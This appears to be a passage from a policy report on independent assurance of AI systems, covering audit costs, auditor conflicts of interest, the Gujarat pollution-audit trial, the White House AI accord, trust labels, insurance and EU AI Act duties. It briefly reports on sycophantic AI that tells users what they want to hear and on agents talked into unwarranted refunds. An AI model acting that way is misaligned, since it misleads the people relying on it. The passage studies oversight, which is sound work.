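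Newer techniques would let an assessor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a protected area of an Nvidia chip. So far it has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The developer shouldn't see an outside auditor's test questions, because they could then end up in its next model's training data. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on those questions without permission.

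Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. The paper puts an AAL-1 audit at roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year, though all these estimates are very uncertain. The company's engineers also have to spend time answering questions. These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing, but a start-up with ten employees could not pay them. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article about the White House accord on AI, warns that assessment will leave gaps across the market if smaller firms can't afford it, and says requirements should match the risk. Desai's point holds even though her firm sells AI assurance and she would gain from wider demand.

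A company can also buy too little assurance even when it can afford more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fault that would cause $20 million of harm. An AAL-1 audit for $400,000 would find the fault 30% of the time, and an AAL-2 audit for $1 million would find it 60% of the time. The deeper audit costs $600,000 more and prevents $600,000 more in expected harm, so it just pays for itself. But if half of the harm would fall on people who could never recover their losses from the company, the deeper audit saves the company only $300,000, and it will choose the cheaper one. These figures are invented, but companies do face this incentive, which is one argument for letting someone else decide how deep the audit goes.

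### When the client pays

Suppose the bank pays its assessor £30,000 a year, and an unfavourable report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%. Reporting unfavourable findings honestly would then cost the assessor £15,000 in expected income from the next year alone. This can bias the assessment without anyone offering a bribe. The assessor may sincerely come to see doubtful answers as correct, and the bank may prefer an assessor who it believes understands the business.

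AI assessors depend on developers for access as well as money, which gives them another reason to please developers. Even a charity that takes no fee can lose early access to the next model. Developers also negotiate the terms of each assessment privately, and some have published results without naming the evaluator.

The usual safeguards come from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result, require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. They would also keep lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and separate auditing from consulting. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence when it pays more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. That limit would be hard to apply in advanced AI, where an assessor may have only four or five possible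 clients.

These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the client still hires the assessor. Insurers could pay assessors instead, regulators could pay them from a common fund, or the whole industry could contribute through a levy. Brundage and colleagues find the first two particularly promising, since an insurer loses money if the assessor is wrong, but they do not recommend any one model because there is so little evidence. The best evidence comes from Indian factories.

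### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and members of each team needed degrees in specified subjects. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

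Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
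- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges revisited a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

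Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system. For particulates, a form of air pollution, the plants' usual auditors reported that only 7% of readings were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors appear to have been making up figures that would satisfy the regulator without looking too good.

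Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits, compared with about 5% under the new system. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that three of the researchers and their colleague belong to, reports a 28% cut in emissions. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

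The experiment has two limitations. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much random assignment, central payment or the repeat visits would achieve separately, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped. Also, about 30% of the plants filed no audit report in any one year. The proportion was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing plants hardly changed the main results, so the missing reports are unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

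### What would work for AI

The trial is strong evidence that paying for audits differently can change what auditors report. Incentives strongly affected qualified engineers, so they would probably affect AI assessors too. It is less certain how well the same remedy would work for AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Pollution is easier to check than the safety of a model. The engineers could repeat the auditors' measurements with the same instruments, usually within a couple of weeks, and compare the results with a legal limit. Two competent, honest teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The model may also have changed by the time the second team tests it.

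Repeat checks suit any part of an AI assessment that has a fairly definite answer. Suppose the bank's assessor knows that 12 of the 600 drafts are wrong but reports only six. If a second assessor marks a random 120 of the same drafts, there is about a 74% chance that the sample contains at least one of the six hidden errors. Asking the assistant 120 new questions would be much less effective, because with an error rate of 2% it would give only two or three wrong answers, too few to show that the reported 1% was false. The second assessor therefore needs the original answers, and the bank should keep them.

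Random assignment requires a good supply of assessors. In its first year, the Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms doing much the same work. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of advanced AI, and each organisation tends to focus on its own subject, such as deception or biological risks. If only two teams can test a model for help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little independence. Central payment does not depend on having many assessors and could start sooner.

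The plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on what it read. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them. An honest report on an AI system will have less effect if nobody who reads it can delay a release, refuse to buy the product or impose a fine.

### The dispute at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. An AAL-2 audit includes interviews with staff about how the company makes decisions in practice, and these are of little use if staff are afraid to answer.

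On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

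The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

At least one of the two accounts is incomplete, and the public evidence does not settle which is closer to the truth. A company may legitimately punish employees who leak secrets, even to an assessor it works with. But colleagues who hear only that people lost their jobs after dealing with an assessor may say less to the next one, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. A written agreement could reduce this risk by stating what staff may share, through which channel, and who decides doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues also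 want protected channels for whistleblowers, which would matter most when the agreement itself is too restrictive.

### Certifying people, procedures or firms

Even an independent assessor can be incompetent. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of assessors.

| Option | What somebody checks | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual's skills and knowledge | Clients can see that an assessor's staff are qualified, and recruits get a clearer career path | It depends on training and qualifications that are still incomplete |
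| Process certification | A particular procedure, such as a bias audit | Services become more consistent between providers | It is slow and expensive, and fixes a procedure while good practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial | UKAS already accredits assessors in many other fields | AI assurance services vary so much that general requirements are hard to write |

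The government preferred professional certification in the near term and thought the market was not mature enough for the other two. It cited a long-established scheme for cyber security products, processes and systems as a warning about process certification. Approval under that scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The government also pointed out that assurance providers often combine several procedures for one client, so certifying one procedure might give little assurance about the whole job.

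The government planned to start with a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations rather than set up a regulated profession immediately. The consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that assessors need, and a map of the information they require from clients. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

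When the roadmap came out, no UKAS-accredited body issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS began to fill that gap in August 2026 by accrediting PECB, but only for people who set up or audit management systems.

The Gujarat trial gives a reason to doubt that certification will be enough. The auditors already had certificates and relevant degrees, yet they falsely reported a large share of readings. They became much more accurate when somebody else paid them and checked their work. Certification can keep out people who don't know how to test an AI system, which is worth doing in a new field, but it does much less about people who know how and have a reason not to look closely.

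Accreditation could address both problems if the accrediting body repeated some of the assessors' work instead of mainly reading their procedures. Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this for advanced AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body would set standards for auditors, inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also run a public register of who audits each company and what they concluded, which would make it easy to notice when a company keeps changing auditors.

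Any such body could come under the influence of the firms it oversees, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also worry that good auditors will avoid the riskiest systems if an honest mistake, or an honest report that lowers a client's share price, could lead to a ruinous lawsuit. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, limited so that harmed customers can always sue someone.

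The supply of assessors is also a legal question in the EU. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to independent outside evaluations, including after release, but Brundage and colleagues note that this commitment applies only to the extent that the companies can find qualified evaluators. A developer could choose a weak evaluator if the standard for qualification is low, or say that nobody suitable was available if it is very high. At the start of 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

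### The White House accord

In the United States, the largest developers have now promised to hire outside auditors, though these questions are still unsettled. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers the term.

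*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and try to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will check them again. A committee of independent board members will then receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

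This structure is sensible and resembles the way large companies handle their accounts. It also goes further than testing models, because the auditor has to assess whether the company's controls work. But the accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord contained no dates, so the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan lists SpaceX among the companies in place of xAI.

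The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the audits. Desai notes that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her examples are an assessor who helped design the controls under review, and a scope so narrow that it leaves out major risks.

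The order of the deadlines also makes the auditors' work harder. The companies are to choose their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor that starts in early January may have little to assess the controls against except the company's existing policies. The auditor could use the time to help write the standards, but would then be checking its own work.

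The companies could fill most of these gaps when they sign the contracts. They could publish the auditor's name, the scope, the level of access, the fee and the date of the report, and give the auditor the right to publish a summary without the company's permission. The pledge doesn't require any of this, so a company could meet the December deadline with a three-week test of one model, done by a firm that helped design the company's controls, and never publish the result.

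## Making the evidence usable by consumers, business buyers and insurers

Consumers, business buyers and insurers can all use an auditor's published findings, but they need them in different forms. A bank customer has a few seconds to decide whether to believe an AI system's answer about a fee. A company buying an AI system has weeks to review the evidence, probably with a lawyer's help. An insurer mainly wants to know how much the system's mistakes might cost.

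### Seals, grades, fact sheets and reports

| Format | What a reader learns | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail seal | The assistant met a set minimum when somebody checked it | How narrowly it passed, and what the check left out |
| Graded label | Roughly how it compares with other assistants | Which strengths made up for which weaknesses |
| Short fact sheet | The version, claims, results, uncertainty and known limits | The details of how testers chose and marked the questions |
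| Full report | The method, the raw counts and individual failures | Anything the company keeps secret, and in practice most of the rest, because few people will read it |

A graded label also needs more evidence than a seal. Suppose a label gives an A to assistants that get at most 0.5% of customer answers wrong, a B to those that get up to 1% wrong, and a C to the rest. The bank's estimate of 0.4% would earn an A, but its likely range, 0.18% to 0.84%, covers both A and B. Eight wrong answers to 2,000 new questions would rule out a C, but to rule out a B at the same error rate, the bank would have to mark about 19,000 answers. Without tests of that size, chance will often determine which of two similar products gets the better grade.

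The formats can be combined. The bank could show customers a short statement that links to its one-page summary, which links to the full report. The most useful statement would probably tell customers what to do, for example: "About one answer in 250 is wrong. Check the price list before you pay a charge."

### What label experiments have measured

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use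 the systems rose by 8 points for high-stakes uses and 5 points for low-stakes ones.

People still trusted a labelled system in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. The survey had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers expected.

The label was a real one, the Digital Trust Label from a Swiss non-profit foundation. Auditors check 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A company keeps the label for three years, with two audits in that time. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about it. Eleven understood "security" much as the label's designers did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust.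 The worry is reasonable, since one reliability criterion is that the provider keeps the service running, which the bank's assistant might meet while still quoting the wrong fee.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with comparison groups. In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to screen applicants. Those who saw a label trusted the system more and were more willing to use it. The second, with 232 people, compared a simple label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. On a seven-point scale, the simple label raised people's intention to use the system by 2.2 points and the detailed one by 2.5.

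The third experiment had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the UK population. The detailed label raised the average intention from 3.4 to 4.0, an increase about a quarter as large as in the second experiment. The smaller effect is probably a better guide to how the public would react, because the earlier participants came from social media and had an average age of 28. The label worked about equally well in high- and low-stakes uses, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

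People who had seen a labelled system also rated an unlabelled one lower, at 3.0 instead of 3.3. A small supplier with a good product could therefore lose customers just because it can't afford the label or is still waiting for an audit.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a graded label by showing 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green light. Trust and intention to use rose from red to green, and participants would pay more for a product with a better light. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. If customers assume an unlabelled product is average, a supplier that expects a red light does better by not applying, so a voluntary label doesn't put the expected pressure on every supplier to disclose. Pfeuffer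 therefore wants graded labels to be compulsory.

Pfeuffer assigned the lights at random and never defined what level of product performance each one stood for. That is a fair way to study perception, but the results show that people will respond strongly to a green light without knowing what test it is based on.

Other results are less favourable to labels. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust increased among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification of the system, but they understood verification seals least. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one explanation is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and lose their effect at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025)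 describes the same theory as a ceiling above which a label adds no more trust.

### Whether people decide better

Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer all asked participants about imaginary systems, so the labels could not be right or wrong. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether labels help people choose better products. Testing this requires systems of known quality and participants who make real decisions.

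Erlei and colleagues did this in their simulated market, where an accuracy score led people to better systems unless nearly all the systems were bad. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people tried to detect lies with advice from an AI. People who unknowingly used a poor AI did worse than they would have alone, but they recovered once they learned how good it was. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew its quality, so disclosure was useful mainly as a warning. In both experiments, people saw how well the AI did the task in front of them, which is much more specific than a seal for "trustworthy AI".

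An experiment with 644 people tested the effect of certifying an AI that looked for bacterial infestation. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI advice, reports that before using the system, people trusted a certified version slightly more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate. Certification made an unreliable system more disappointing, but it also led people to follow that system's correct advice more often. This last result is encouraging, but it needs checking against the researchers' own account.

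Warnings can change people's opinions of an AI without changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some participants saw no label, some saw a notice that they were dealing with an AI, and others saw one of two warnings about sycophancy. The notice had no detectable effect. The warnings lowered trust in the AI by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

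A bank should therefore test how its label affects customers' behaviour, as well as asking whether they find it reassuring. It could give volunteers an invented account and an assistant that sometimes quotes a wrong fee, show the label to half of them, and count how many in each group check the price list before paying. It could also ask them what the label covers. If the group shown the label trusts the assistant more but catches fewer wrong fees, the label is doing harm.

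### Singapore's graded security label

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which its Cyber Security Agency launched in 2020 for smart home devices, is a working model of a graded label. A device can earn one of four levels:

1. The device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password and receiving security updates.
2. The developer also designed it with security in mind, for example by analysing likely threats.
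3. An approved laboratory also examines its software for known weaknesses.
4. An approved laboratory also tries to break into it.

The first two levels rely on the developer's own declaration, and the upper two add outside tests. The grade therefore mostly indicates how thoroughly somebody has checked the device, much like the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies. A manufacturer can start cheaply and move up later. In 2021 Singapore made the first level compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers, where a weakness could expose everything else in the home, so manufacturers could no longer opt out of labelling them.

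A similar label for bank assistants could require a published error rate with its raw counts at the first level and documented release procedures at the second. At the third, an independent team could mark the assistant's answers to new questions, and at the fourth, specialists could try to extract other customers' data. Customers would need to understand that a higher level means stronger evidence, not necessarily fewer wrong answers. The label would also have to expire sooner than Singapore's, which can last as long as the developer provides security updates, up to three years. That is too long for an assistant whose underlying model may change several times a year.

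### How a weak seal attracts the wrong applicants

When the check behind a label is weak, the label can point buyers to less safe options, as it did with website privacy seals. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, a 2011 paper by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared websites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of these seals, with a large set of other sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spyware and junk email. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

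Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of Akerlof's market. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site has much to gain and so more reason to apply. Strict checks would reject the dubious sites, but an issuer that mostly accepts applicants' word will certify them. Seals in general were not the problem, since sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

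TRUSTe also let its evidence go out of date. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped the promised yearly check in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

An AI label could fail in the same way, because experiments suggest that people trust labels whose tests they know nothing about. An issuer can look for early signs of this by testing random samples of certified and uncertified products every year and publishing both failure rates. It should also publish how many applicants it rejects. A rejection rate near zero is a reason to examine the tests more closely, although it could mean that only good suppliers apply.

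### What a business buyer should ask for

A business buyer can ask a supplier more than a consumer can. Desai thinks buyers need to know who assessed a system, whether the assessor had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded. The assessor should disclose any commercial ties to the supplier. Buyers should also ask for the raw test counts, the known failures, the incidents since release and the date when the evidence expires.

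Many suppliers will offer a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's examination of how a service company controls its customers' data, mainly for security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, and is the better one to ask for. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* points out that SOC 2 is voluntary but became almost compulsory because large buyers made it a condition of doing business. A SOC 2 report is good evidence about who can get at a customer's data, but not about whether an AI system answers correctly.

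The buyer then has to compare the supplier's tests with its own use. Suppose the bank is renewing its licence for the language model behind its assistant, and the supplier sends a report with excellent results.

| | Supplier's test | Bank's use | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Model 3.1 | Model 3.2 | Ask what changed, and rely on its own tests until the supplier repeats the report |
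| Task | General knowledge | Accounts, cards and fees | Use the score only to compare models |
| Information | No documents | Price list and account look-up | Test the complete assistant |
| Content filter | Strictest setting | Default setting | Ask for results at the default setting |
| Language | Average over 12 languages | English | Ask for the English result separately |

Together, these differences mean that little of the report applies directly to the bank, though none of them shows that the supplier was dishonest.

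The version is hard to check from answers alone, because a model can word the same answer differently each time and two versions can give identical answers. The bank should ask the supplier to attach a version number to every response, and should store that number in its own logs. It can also run its reserved set of old questions on the day of delivery. A clear change in the error rate would suggest that the model, its settings or another part of the system differs from what the bank tested.

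Evidence stays current only if the contract requires it. The most useful terms for the bank would be:

- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version available for another 60. Marking 600 answers at five minutes each takes 50 hours, or 100 with a second marker, so two days' notice would be useless.
- Each new version comes with new test results, including raw counts. If they are worse than an agreed limit, the bank can leave without a penalty.
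- The supplier reports any serious fault or successful attack within three days, even if it happened at another customer.
- The bank and its assessor may test the model, try to break its safeguards and publish what they find. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, so the contract should say this explicitly.
- If the supplier's evidence was false or out of date, the supplier pays for new tests and for refunds to customers.

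A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The history of SOC 2 suggests that buyers are more likely to get what they want if they all ask for the same thing. A supplier can ignore one bank that accounts for 1% of its sales, but it has a reason to change its standard contract if 40 banks send it the same list.

### How insurers can use the evidence

An insurer needs to convert error rates into financial losses. Suppose the bank refunds every loss its assistant causes. If its 400 wrong answers a month cause the £6,950 in monthly losses calculated earlier, it pays out £83,400 a year. If losses rise in proportion to errors, the range of 180 to 840 wrong answers a month corresponds to about £37,500 to £175,000 a year. A bank can budget for losses of that size without insurance.

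The severe errors are harder to budget for. The bank's test of 600 drafts can't rule out as many as 500 severe errors a month, which would cost £3 million a year at £500 each. If the bank checked 6,000 drafts and found no severe errors, the upper limit would fall to 50 a month, or £300,000 a year. An insurer that has to allow for the worst plausible case could then charge much less, so the larger test might pay for itself.

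Insurers also have to consider whether many clients could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 40 banks, each with a 1% chance of a £5 million claim in any year. The expected cost is £2 million a year. If the banks' faults are unrelated, claims will exceed £15 million less than once in a thousand years. If all 40 use the same model and one bad update affects every bank, the expected cost is still £2 million a year, but the insurer will face £200 million of claims in a single year about once a century. An insurer therefore needs to know which model and version each client uses, even if every client's test results are good.

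Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Such exclusions show that insurers are unsure how to price the risk, or don't want it at present, not that losses have been high. The bank should check both its own policy and its supplier's, because a small supplier's promise to pay for refunds is worth little if its insurer excludes AI and the supplier has no money of its own.

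### AIUC-1 and the evidence on losses

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that wants to combine a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance. Its certificate is called AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, have announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. The accountant examines the client's controls, and technical testers test the agent's behavior and retest it every quarter.

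The combination makes sense, because a company with excellent access controls can still run an agent that gives refunds to anyone who asks persuasively. Quarterly tests are much better than a label that lasts three years, but they still leave gaps. If a fault appears at a random time, the next test will be about six and a half weeks away on average. If a bad update raised the bank's wrong answers from 400 to 1,600 a month, customers would receive about 1,800 extra wrong answers in that time. The bank's monthly sample of live answers would probably catch the fault sooner, and a test before the update might prevent it.

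Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, calls the pairing a promising step. AIUC and the AICPA also benefit from demand for the offering, so their approval doesn't show that certified agents cause fewer losses. When AIUC-1 helps a client get insurance, it matters who pays if the agent fails, because whoever bears the losses has the strongest reason to set a demanding test.

Insurance claims would provide independent evidence of whether certification works. If 2% of uncertified firms and 1% of certified ones made a claim each year, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year. They would also have to adjust for who seeks certification. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make it look more effective than it is, but the TRUSTe seals show that less careful firms can also be the ones more likely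 to seek it. Insurers could speed up this research by pooling anonymous claims data, with a record of each client's certificates, AI model and use.

Investors can use much of the same material before funding an AI company. They can ask which contracts require the company to pay for errors, whether its advertised error rate comes from a test of the current product, and what would happen if its model supplier changed or withdrew the model. Few of the venture investors in the 2026 survey thought their firms had the expertise to judge such answers, so many would need to hire an assessor. The survey recorded what investors believe about responsible companies but did not measure whether companies with better evidence raise more money.

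### A single rating for trustworthiness

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, proposes a more ambitious certificate that customers, buyers, insurers and investors could all use. The paper compares ten existing schemes and standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the Digital Trust Label. It rates only the Digital Trust Label as strong at giving the market a usable signal, and finds that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits people.

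The proposed certificate would have tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that responsible companies already produce, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit, for example that a system had improved people's access to a service. An independent body would run the scheme and raise the thresholds as measurement improved. One model for the scheme is LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. A building earns credits in areas such as energy, water and materials, and does not have to be perfect in any of them.

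The paper responds to three objections. The first is that companies lack the means to measure all this, and the paper answers that the lowest tier needs little new evidence. The second is that regulation would be better, and the paper answers that certification can work alongside the law and start sooner. The third, which it treats as the most serious, is that buyers might not care. The paper concludes that the certificate has to become part of purchasing rules, investors' due diligence and insurance pricing. That is probably right, but insurers will need to see that the certificate predicts losses before they give a discount for it.

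A harder problem is that a single rating hides trade-offs between tasks, which organisations may weigh differently. Suppose assistant A scores 95 out of 100 for quoting fees correctly and 60 for recognising customers in debt who need to speak to a person, while assistant B scores 80 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 82.5 to 77.5. Weights of 80% and 20% would better suit a bank whose customers mostly ask about fees, and A then wins by 88 to 81. A debt charity might reverse those weights, in which case B wins by 84 to 67.

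Adding up credits, as LEED does, also creates a problem because good results in one area can offset bad results in another. That is reasonable for a building with good insulation and poor water use, but an assistant that discloses other people's balances should not be able to make up for it by being accurate about fees.

The paper's own principles also make a universal ranking difficult. It calls for results that people can compare across systems, but it also calls for the communities a system affects to define what counts as a benefit. Bank customers might choose shorter waiting times, while a debt charity's clients might choose fewer missed payments. A test can put both on one scale only if somebody decides how much each is worth.

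The scheme would be more useful if it certified a system for a stated use, set a minimum score for each serious harm and published the separate scores beside the overall tier. Buyers could then weight the scores themselves. Customers could still look at a simple label, which for the bank's assistant might read "certified for questions in English about accounts, cards and fees". A debt charity reading that label would know it needed different evidence.

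## How regulators use the evidence

Applying for a label is voluntary, but a regulator can demand the bank's evidence about its assistant. If the evidence is missing or bad, the regulator can fine the bank or order it to stop using the assistant. Regulators use evidence to decide whether a product may go on sale, check that companies obey the rules, monitor products in use and investigate failures.

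Evidence that works for one of these jobs may be no use for another. A regulator might let the assistant launch based on the bank's 600 marked drafts. But to find out why a particular customer was given the wrong fee in March, an investigator needs the record of the conversation and the price list the bank had loaded that day.

### Admitting products under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the most evidence for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. The bank's assistant is not high-risk, but the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system if it built a version that assessed loan applicants in the EU.

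Before using the system, the bank would then have to write technical documentation describing its purpose, design and training data, its accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, its foreseeable risks, and the plans for human oversight and for monitoring it in use. Providers must keep the documents for ten years, so an authority that suspects a problem in 2035 can still examine what the bank knew in 2028.

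For most of the high-risk uses the EU AI Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does its own assessment, and no outsider has to review the evidence before launch. The provider checks its quality management and documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in an EU database.

Third-party assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need such assessment under other laws, such as many medical devices. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority. A provider of a biometric system can avoid third-party assessment only by following harmonised standards in full, so the lack of standards leads more of these providers to use notified bodies. For AI inside regulated products, the European Union clarified in July 2026 that a high-risk component does not automatically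 trigger third-party assessment. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the law on the product allows it.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Its stated reason is that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies made compliance harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

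| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules that apply so far |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

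Notified bodies that already work under product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This is meant to ease the shortage of assessors. The period ends about six months before the rules for those products apply. To continue after that, a body will need to be designated under the AI Act.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

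The company that supplies the bank's language model has separate duties, which the delay did not affect. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it for the authorities and give companies that build on it the information they need. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole. They must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to rely only on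 the developer's report, though it needs enough skilled staff to use this power.

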